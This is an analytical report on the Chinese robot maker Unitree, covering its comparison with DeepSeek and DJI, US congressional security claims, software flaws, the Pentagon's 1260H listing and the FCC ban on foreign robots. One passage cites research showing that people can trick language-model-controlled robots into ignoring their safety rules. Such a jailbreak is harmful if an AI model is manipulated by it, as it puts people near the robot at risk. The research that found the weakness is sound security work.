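European writers were cooler about the DeepSeek comparison. *Rise of the robots*, in the British trade magazine *New Electronics*, likened the arrival of humanoids to DeepSeek's "disruptive emergence", but noted that DeepSeek had not so far lived up to the hype.

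MERICS was more concerned with the electric-car race, in which, by its account, many Chinese companies with state support learned to make cheap vehicles, became technically competent and are now poised to conquer the world market. It warned that European companies could face a repeat in robotics. European firms also supply China's robot industry. Germany's Schaeffler and two Japanese companies make 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. MERICS imagined a future in which Chinese robots built with German and Japanese components make the cars that Germany and Japan used to make best.

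According to the MERICS report, Chinese humanoids lack precision and dexterity, and UBTech's founder says those in factories are only half as efficient as people. MERICS says the robots in videos of dancing and kickboxing are usually following a program or a human operator. It also considers the industry's reliance on Nvidia a risk, because Washington could one day extend its export controls to the chips inside robots.

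The German government took a friendlier view. On 26 February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited Unitree in Hangzhou and watched a demonstration, as part of a trade trip that had included a ride in a self-driving Mercedes in Beijing that morning. A photo series on Bundeskanzler, the chancellor's official website, described the company's humanoids as "high-quality". Wang spoke of the German market's potential and of working with German companies, according to Gasgoo's *German Chancellor Merz Visits Unitree Robotics; Wang Xingxing*. DW's live coverage (2026) of the trip also included a cooperation agreement between the German football league and China's state media group. Nineteen days after Merz's visit, a US House subcommittee held a hearing at which DeepSeek and Unitree were named together as national security risks, as Fenkell's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection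 Hearing Testimony* (2026) records.

Many Europeans may know Unitree's robots without knowing the company. Edward Warchocki, a talkative humanoid robot in Poland that once chased off a pack of wild boars, has more than a million social media followers. Tech Brew pointed out that it is a Unitree G1.

### How well the comparison fits

Low cost is the part that fits best. Unitree's discount is real, even if the popular price comparisons exaggerate it.

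The comparison with DeepSeek also holds for the surprise Unitree caused, though less closely. The gala and the videos that followed startled people who had not been following the field. But USCC's *Humanoid Robots* (2024), a paper from a commission that advises Congress, had already judged Chinese humanoids competitive in weight, height and speed three months before DeepSeek's R1 came out.

DeepSeek made people ask whether US chip controls worked, while Unitree's success made them ask whether the US needed an industrial policy. In early 2025, Tesla, Boston Dynamics and other American companies called for a national robotics strategy. Unitree's success doesn't show whether the chip controls work, because they have not focused on the chips that go inside robots.

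The comparison fails on parity with the leading product. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the tasks reasoning models are built for. Unitree's robots match or beat their rivals at movement, and by the gala of February 2026 Chinese humanoids were doing backflips and martial arts, though some of the experts in Taipei Times (2026) cautioned viewers that the show was also state propaganda. But there was no leading robot for Unitree to match at useful work, because nobody had solved generalisation.

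One analyst suggested a way around this in USAGM's *Humanoid robots gain ground in China’s tech landscape*, arguing that ten robots at 90% efficiency are better than one perfect robot. That is true of many products, but the robots still have to be good enough to be worth having.

Wang's forecasts show how far off he thinks that is. In February 2025 he expected general-purpose AI models for robots by the end of the year (Sun, 2025, *General-Purpose Large Models for Robots Will be Achieved by Yearend*). By June he said only that the ChatGPT moment "still requires some time" (Ngo, 2025, *China’s Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing*). In August he estimated the wait at one to three years (The Star, 2025, *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says*), one to five years (Yicai), and two to five years (Geopolitechs, *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*).

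A year later, the "ChatGPT moment" for robots had not come. In July 2026, Wang said it was two to three years away at the earliest, according to TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026), while his colleague Irving Chen said two to five years in KrASIA's *China’s Unitree says “GPT moment” for robots remains years away*. The Jerusalem Post's *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots* reported that Wang's estimate was still two to three years in August. By October he had shortened it to one to two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

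The forecasts that Unitree's founder has made since August 2025 vary, but all of them allow for a breakthrough in the summer of 2028. Although he has every reason to talk up his robots, he has consistently said that their usefulness lies in the future. TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’* reports that in October he expected OpenAI's GPT-7 to power the breakthrough. He was therefore waiting for a model from the company that DeepSeek had become famous for rivalling.

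### Drones or electric cars?

Knuhtsen and colleagues prefer to compare Unitree with DJI, the Chinese drone maker where Wang briefly worked. DJI's Phantom 1 of 2013 cost $679, flew for ten minutes and had no camera. Hobbyists bought it anyway, because building their own drone cost about twice as much. DJI itself made the flight controller, the hardest component, and used the income to improve the product. In 2014 it added a stabilised camera, which gave estate agents, wedding photographers and farm surveyors a reason to buy. By 2016 or 2017 it had about 70% of the consumer market, and several Western competitors had given up or were about to.

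Unitree's history follows this pattern closely, with researchers in place of hobbyists and robot joints in place of flight controllers. Unlike the DeepSeek comparison, this one also explains why Unitree's prices are hard to match. Anyone could download R1 and study it within hours, but a competitor who wants to match Unitree's prices has to build factories and find suppliers.

Electric cars are a better guide to China's robotics industry as a whole, with its many companies, eager local governments and price wars. Wang has said that robotics is where electric cars were a decade ago. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note that competition between provinces wasted a lot of money on electric cars but still produced world-leading companies. The same could happen with humanoids, though Unitree might not be among the survivors.

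DJI is a closer match for Unitree itself than BYD is, but both comparisons use companies already known to have succeeded, and both companies' products had an easier path to usefulness. People already knew what a car was for. BYD had to make its batteries cheap and compact enough, and when it did, its sales of new electric cars rose from 189,000 in 2020 to 600,000 the next year. A drone needed a steady camera, and its pilot decided where to point it. Better hardware was enough in both cases because a person was still in control. A person can also control a humanoid remotely, but then the owner has to pay for both the robot and the operator.

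## The congressional letter of May 2025 and the security case against Unitree

On 6 May 2025, while analysts were still comparing Unitree with DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China (2025) sent a letter asking the US government to investigate the company. All 24 members, Republicans and Democrats, signed it. They addressed it to the heads of the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic devices for sale, and asked each to consider putting Unitree on a list.

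The members presented Unitree as an example of Chinese robot makers that give "direct support" to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Their 28 footnotes vary a good deal in quality.

### The claims and the footnotes

Chinese procurement notices are among the letter's better evidence. The members cite notices of robot sales to Beihang University and the North University of China, both known for weapons research. The North University notice, from 2022, concerns a project in "Ordnance Science and Technology". The Beihang notice's title, which refers to force-feedback gloves, is less obviously military. Other notices concern robot dogs for a special police unit in Tianjin.

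The evidence for some of the more alarming claims is weaker. The members cite a post by someone called "Unaging Captain" on a Chinese content platform for the claim that Unitree's B2 quadruped has upgrades for "complex battlefield use". They also state as fact, citing a WeChat post and an article with "speculation" in its title, that Unitree signed a partnership in 2025 with Jianshe, one of the companies behind a PLA robot called the "Machine Wolf".

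On state funding, the members point out that Unitree is one of Hangzhou's "six little dragons", a group of favoured local companies that includes DeepSeek. They also cite its address in a zone for "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces, and emergency money that saved it from collapse. This is good evidence of official favour. But the members put the city's technology fund at $140 billion, while a later congressional letter put it at 140 billion yuan, about $19.5 billion. Neither figure shows how much of the fund went to Unitree.

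The members also worried about Unitree robots inside American institutions. They cite two Army purchasing waivers, one for two Go1s in September 2023 and one for a Go2 a year later. Reuters later described the 2023 pair as Go2s. The members also write that one vendor planned to put 100 robots into a state prison system and hoped eventually for 1,000, but they do not name the vendor or cite a source.

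### What the three lists do

The 1260H list names companies that the Pentagon judges to be Chinese military companies. The 2021 law that created the list imposed no immediate penalty, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A later law barred the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies, directly from 30 June 2026 and indirectly from a year after that, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. A listing also makes it more likely that Washington will restrict American investment in the company, but it does not stop a university or a police force from buying the company's robots.

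Anyone who exports American goods or technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence. Listing Unitree would threaten what it buys, such as Nvidia's onboard computers, more than what it sells.

The FCC's Covered List matters most to American customers. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the US, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The FCC can add equipment only after national security agencies determine that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk.

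The members of Congress treated several worries together in four pages of text, and many commentators have done the same since. The worries are easier to judge separately, because evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### Military use

In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at Golden Dragon, an annual exercise with Cambodian troops. A Chinese soldier said in the broadcast that the robot could replace people in reconnaissance and in striking targets. The PLA brought two robot dogs to the exercise, weighing about 15 kg and 50 kg, according to Janes, a defence publisher. *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*, a Guardian article republished by AOL, noted that Unitree's name was clearly visible on the armed robot, which looked like a consumer product with an ordinary rifle bolted on top. In April 2025 a PLA propaganda video again showed an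 armed Unitree robot, according to Kharon, a firm that researches companies' security ties.

Unitree signed a pledge in 2022, with Boston Dynamics and four other companies, not to weaponise its robots. In 2024 it denied selling to the Chinese military. In August 2025 it said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications.

The footage shows that the PLA has Unitree robots, but not how it got them. Armies and arms enthusiasts can buy a $1,600 robot like anyone else. The US Army bought Unitree robots through American distributors, and an American company sells a flamethrower-equipped robot dog that Boston Dynamics considers an obvious rebranded Unitree. However, Unitree told The Wire China that it had no business with military-affiliated parties. If the procurement notices are accurate, that claim is hard to reconcile with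 the university sales, unless Unitree does not count weapons researchers at a civilian university as military-affiliated.

*The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) makes a better argument than the committee did. Sun thinks Unitree "isn't really lying" and that this is the problem. He argues that the Chinese state brings civilian technology to the military through channels such as universities, without a direct order, a secret contract or the company's consent. If he is right, no promise from Unitree could resolve the security concern. But the same reasoning applies to every Chinese company that makes a useful robot, so it supports a rule for all of them more than a case against Unitree in particular.

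Other researchers think the robots matter a great deal to the PLA. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that robot dogs are central to the PLA's plans for AI-driven warfare and "are not propaganda props". Kharon's review of Unitree's share-offering documents found that they left out the company's military ties.

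### Data collection

The best evidence about how Unitree handles data is its own privacy policy, under which it stores users' data in China, where the law obliges companies to cooperate with state security. Unitree also uses iFlytek, a company on the US Entity List since 2019, to process speech. In September 2025, researchers in the US and Europe reported that a Unitree humanoid sends audio and visual data to servers in China.

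Unitree told The Wire China that it does not obtain "private or sensitive data" without the user's authorisation. The statement does not specify whether accepting a privacy policy counts as authorisation. The committee's evidence shows that Chinese authorities could demand the data, but not that they have.

How much this matters depends on where the robot works. Many mobile robots carry lidar, a laser sensor that builds a three-dimensional map of their surroundings. Michael Robbins, head of the trade association AUVSI, warned Congress that such maps could reveal the layout of a port or power plant and how people move around it. A spy would have much less use for a map of a university laboratory.

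### Software flaws

In March 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, reported that Unitree's Go1 contained an undocumented remote-access service. It was on by default and connected the robot to servers in China. An outsider who got into the service could control the robot or watch its video. The researchers found 1,900 connected robots. The committee wrote of "Unitree robots" in general, although the title of the researchers' report names only the Go1, a model from 2021. The September 2025 team found a different problem, which let an attacker take over a humanoid wirelessly.

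Makris and Finisterre called the Go1 service a "backdoor". They acknowledged that such services have legitimate uses but objected that Unitree had installed this one without its customers' knowledge or consent. To most readers, the word suggests a secret entrance for spies, which is a stronger charge than the one they made.

The evidence points more towards poor engineering than espionage. An intelligence agency would want access that only it could use, but this service was badly protected against outsiders. Someone at Unitree still chose to install it without telling customers, so it was not simply a mistake. Poor engineering is also a security risk for a police force, because governments can exploit the same flaws as hobbyists.

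Unitree's handling of the reports does not help its case. It told The Wire China that it would "definitely" fix flaws immediately if customers gave it clear information. But Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, one of the September researchers, said the company had rebuffed his offer to fly to China to help. Unitree did not answer a question about this.

Unitree's security is hard to compare with its competitors'. Matthew Malchano, the head of software at Boston Dynamics, told Congress that the private studies were "one-off" and that he knew of no comprehensive government study, and he asked for one. He argued that the flaws expose users to third parties even if Unitree meant no harm, and avoided claiming that they were deliberate.

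### Dependence on a subsidised supplier

Malchano worried most about the market. He testified that Boston Dynamics' Spot dominated sales to researchers from 2020 to 2022, but that Unitree had come to dominate them within the 12 to 18 months before the hearing. He expected factories, energy companies and police forces to follow, partly because developers tend to write new software for the robot that most people already own. He named five American police and public safety agencies that had recently bought Chinese robot dogs.

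He blamed the low prices of Chinese robots on state support, and pointed to Unitree's status as a "Little Giant", a title that China's industry ministry gives to specialised smaller companies. The title makes them eligible for provincial money, lower taxes and research grants. According to Kharon, Unitree said in its filings that "favorable policies" give Chinese robot makers an advantage in speed and cost. Malchano went further and accused China of selling robots below cost, which does not fit the healthy profit margins in Unitree's accounts.

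China's robot makers also depend on foreign parts. Sunny Cheung, a researcher whose testimony the committee cited, listed AI chips, torque sensors and precision gears among the parts the industry as a whole still needed from abroad (Cheung 2025). But according to a 2026 RUSI commentary, permanent magnets are the hardest bottleneck to fix, and China makes at least 90% of them. An American company that replaced Unitree's robots with its own would probably still need Chinese magnets for the motors.

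### From the letter to the ban

In December 2025 a group of Republican committee chairmen and Senator Rick Scott asked the Pentagon to add 17 companies to the 1260H list, including DeepSeek and Unitree. Against DeepSeek they cited more than 150 procurement records and a State Department official's statement that the company had willingly helped China's military. They repeated the points about the Cambodian exercise, the Hangzhou zone and the state funds against Unitree, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek* (2025). The letter also gave the size of the technology fund in yuan.

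The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon published a new list that included Unitree on 13 February 2026, then withdrew it the same day without explanation. The House hearing on DeepSeek and Unitree followed on 17 March. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, marvelled that robots that could barely shuffle through a dance a year earlier were now "doing karate". He wanted the government to investigate Chinese robotics data as a security threat.

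Kyle Chan, who had compared Unitree with DeepSeek a year before, told the South China Morning Post that there was "quite a mix of sort of admiration and fear" about China's industrial policy. That description fits the hearing well. He expected no major policy changes soon, according to The Star's *US sounds alarm over China's humanoid robots amid security concerns*, but his forecast proved wrong in less than three months.

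On 3 June, John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, and two colleagues introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would have security agencies review humanoids and quadrupeds from China and other adversaries, and put any they judged too dangerous on the Covered List. Robots the agencies did not review within a year would be added automatically, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026).

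Five days later, on 8 June, the Pentagon released its final 1260H list, which included Unitree and was formally published on 10 June. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two grounds: that a Chinese state body indirectly owns Unitree and is indirectly affiliated with it, and that Unitree knowingly accepted government help as a "Little Giant". The Pentagon cites affiliation with the PLA for some other companies, including two drone makers, but not for Unitree, and it does not mention the armed robots. It has to publish only the unclassified part of the list, so it may have more evidence. On the public record, though, it designated Unitree for its links with the Chinese state, a less serious charge than the committee had made.

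China's Commerce Ministry protested that Washington was using national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026).

On 28 July, a day after a White House task force sent it a finding on robots, the FCC added all foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids and quadrupeds, to the Covered List. The rule depends on where a robot is made, not who makes it, so a new German or Japanese humanoid also needs an exemption from the Pentagon (FCC, 2026). In practice the target is China, since Reuters' sources expected many suppliers from other countries to get exemptions, according to Ma (2026) in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*.

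The ban covers only new models. Unitree told investors that the G1, H2, R1, Go2, B2 and A2 were all authorised and could stay on sale, but warned that the FCC might later extend the ban to them. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the FCC has already proposed barring some drones it had previously approved. The US accounted for 13.3% of Unitree's revenue in the latest period covered by its prospectus, down from 19.5% in the period before, so losing the US market would hurt the company but not ruin it.

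This makes the rule better at addressing dependence than the security flaws. It keeps out robots that nobody has tested but leaves on sale the ones that send data to China. The FCC will also let authorised robots receive software updates until at least January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. That is sensible, because known flaws would stay open without updates, but it means customers must keep trusting the manufacturer's software.

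### Who would pay, and who would gain

The Wire China found in late 2025 that American universities, police forces and the US Army were still buying Unitree robots despite opposition in Washington. The Army had set aside more than $60,000 for four robot dogs since 2023, and told officials that one of them moved differently from other available robots and suited its research laboratory. Federal grants had paid for studies that made Unitree's robots more agile and autonomous.

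The committee's evidence against Unitree had included work by Alex Robey, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who saw no affordable American alternative. He and his colleagues showed that people could trick robots controlled by language models into ignoring safety rules. Robey evidently did not think these weaknesses were a reason for laboratories to stop using the robots. Such weaknesses are easier to find in a robot that a laboratory can afford.

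Critics of the ban say it could cause American robotics to fall behind. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist, argued in the state-run Global Times that it would raise costs and slow research in the US. He is clearly partisan, but the prices support his argument. So does Malchano's own testimony, which shows how quickly researchers moved to the cheaper robot when they had the choice.

Supporters of restrictions reply that cheap robots do harm that the buyer does not see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told The Wire China that every sale in the US strengthens China's industry and military. Others argue that American companies will not invest in cheaper robots while Unitree can undercut them. Peggy Johnson, who heads the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, welcomed the GUARD Act as "an important market signal".

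Many of these supporters would gain financially from the restrictions. Agility and Boston Dynamics compete with Unitree, AUVSI represents companies that do, and Scale AI sells the kind of data that Fenkell wanted the government to treat as a national asset. Their interest is a reason for caution about their claims that cheap robots are themselves a security threat. The flaws and the armed robots are still real, and the flaws were found by independent researchers who did not sell competing robots.

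The investment argument also depends on someone building the missing product. Boston Dynamics has called for a national robotics strategy since 2023, and Malchano asked Congress to create a commission to prepare one. A ban can give American companies a protected market, but it does not oblige them to sell a robot dog at a price laboratories can afford. Until one does, laboratories can keep buying the Unitree models already on sale, but they may not be able to buy the next ones. Unitree's list of authorised robots includes the H2 but not the H2 Plus, the body that Nvidia chose for its new research humanoid.
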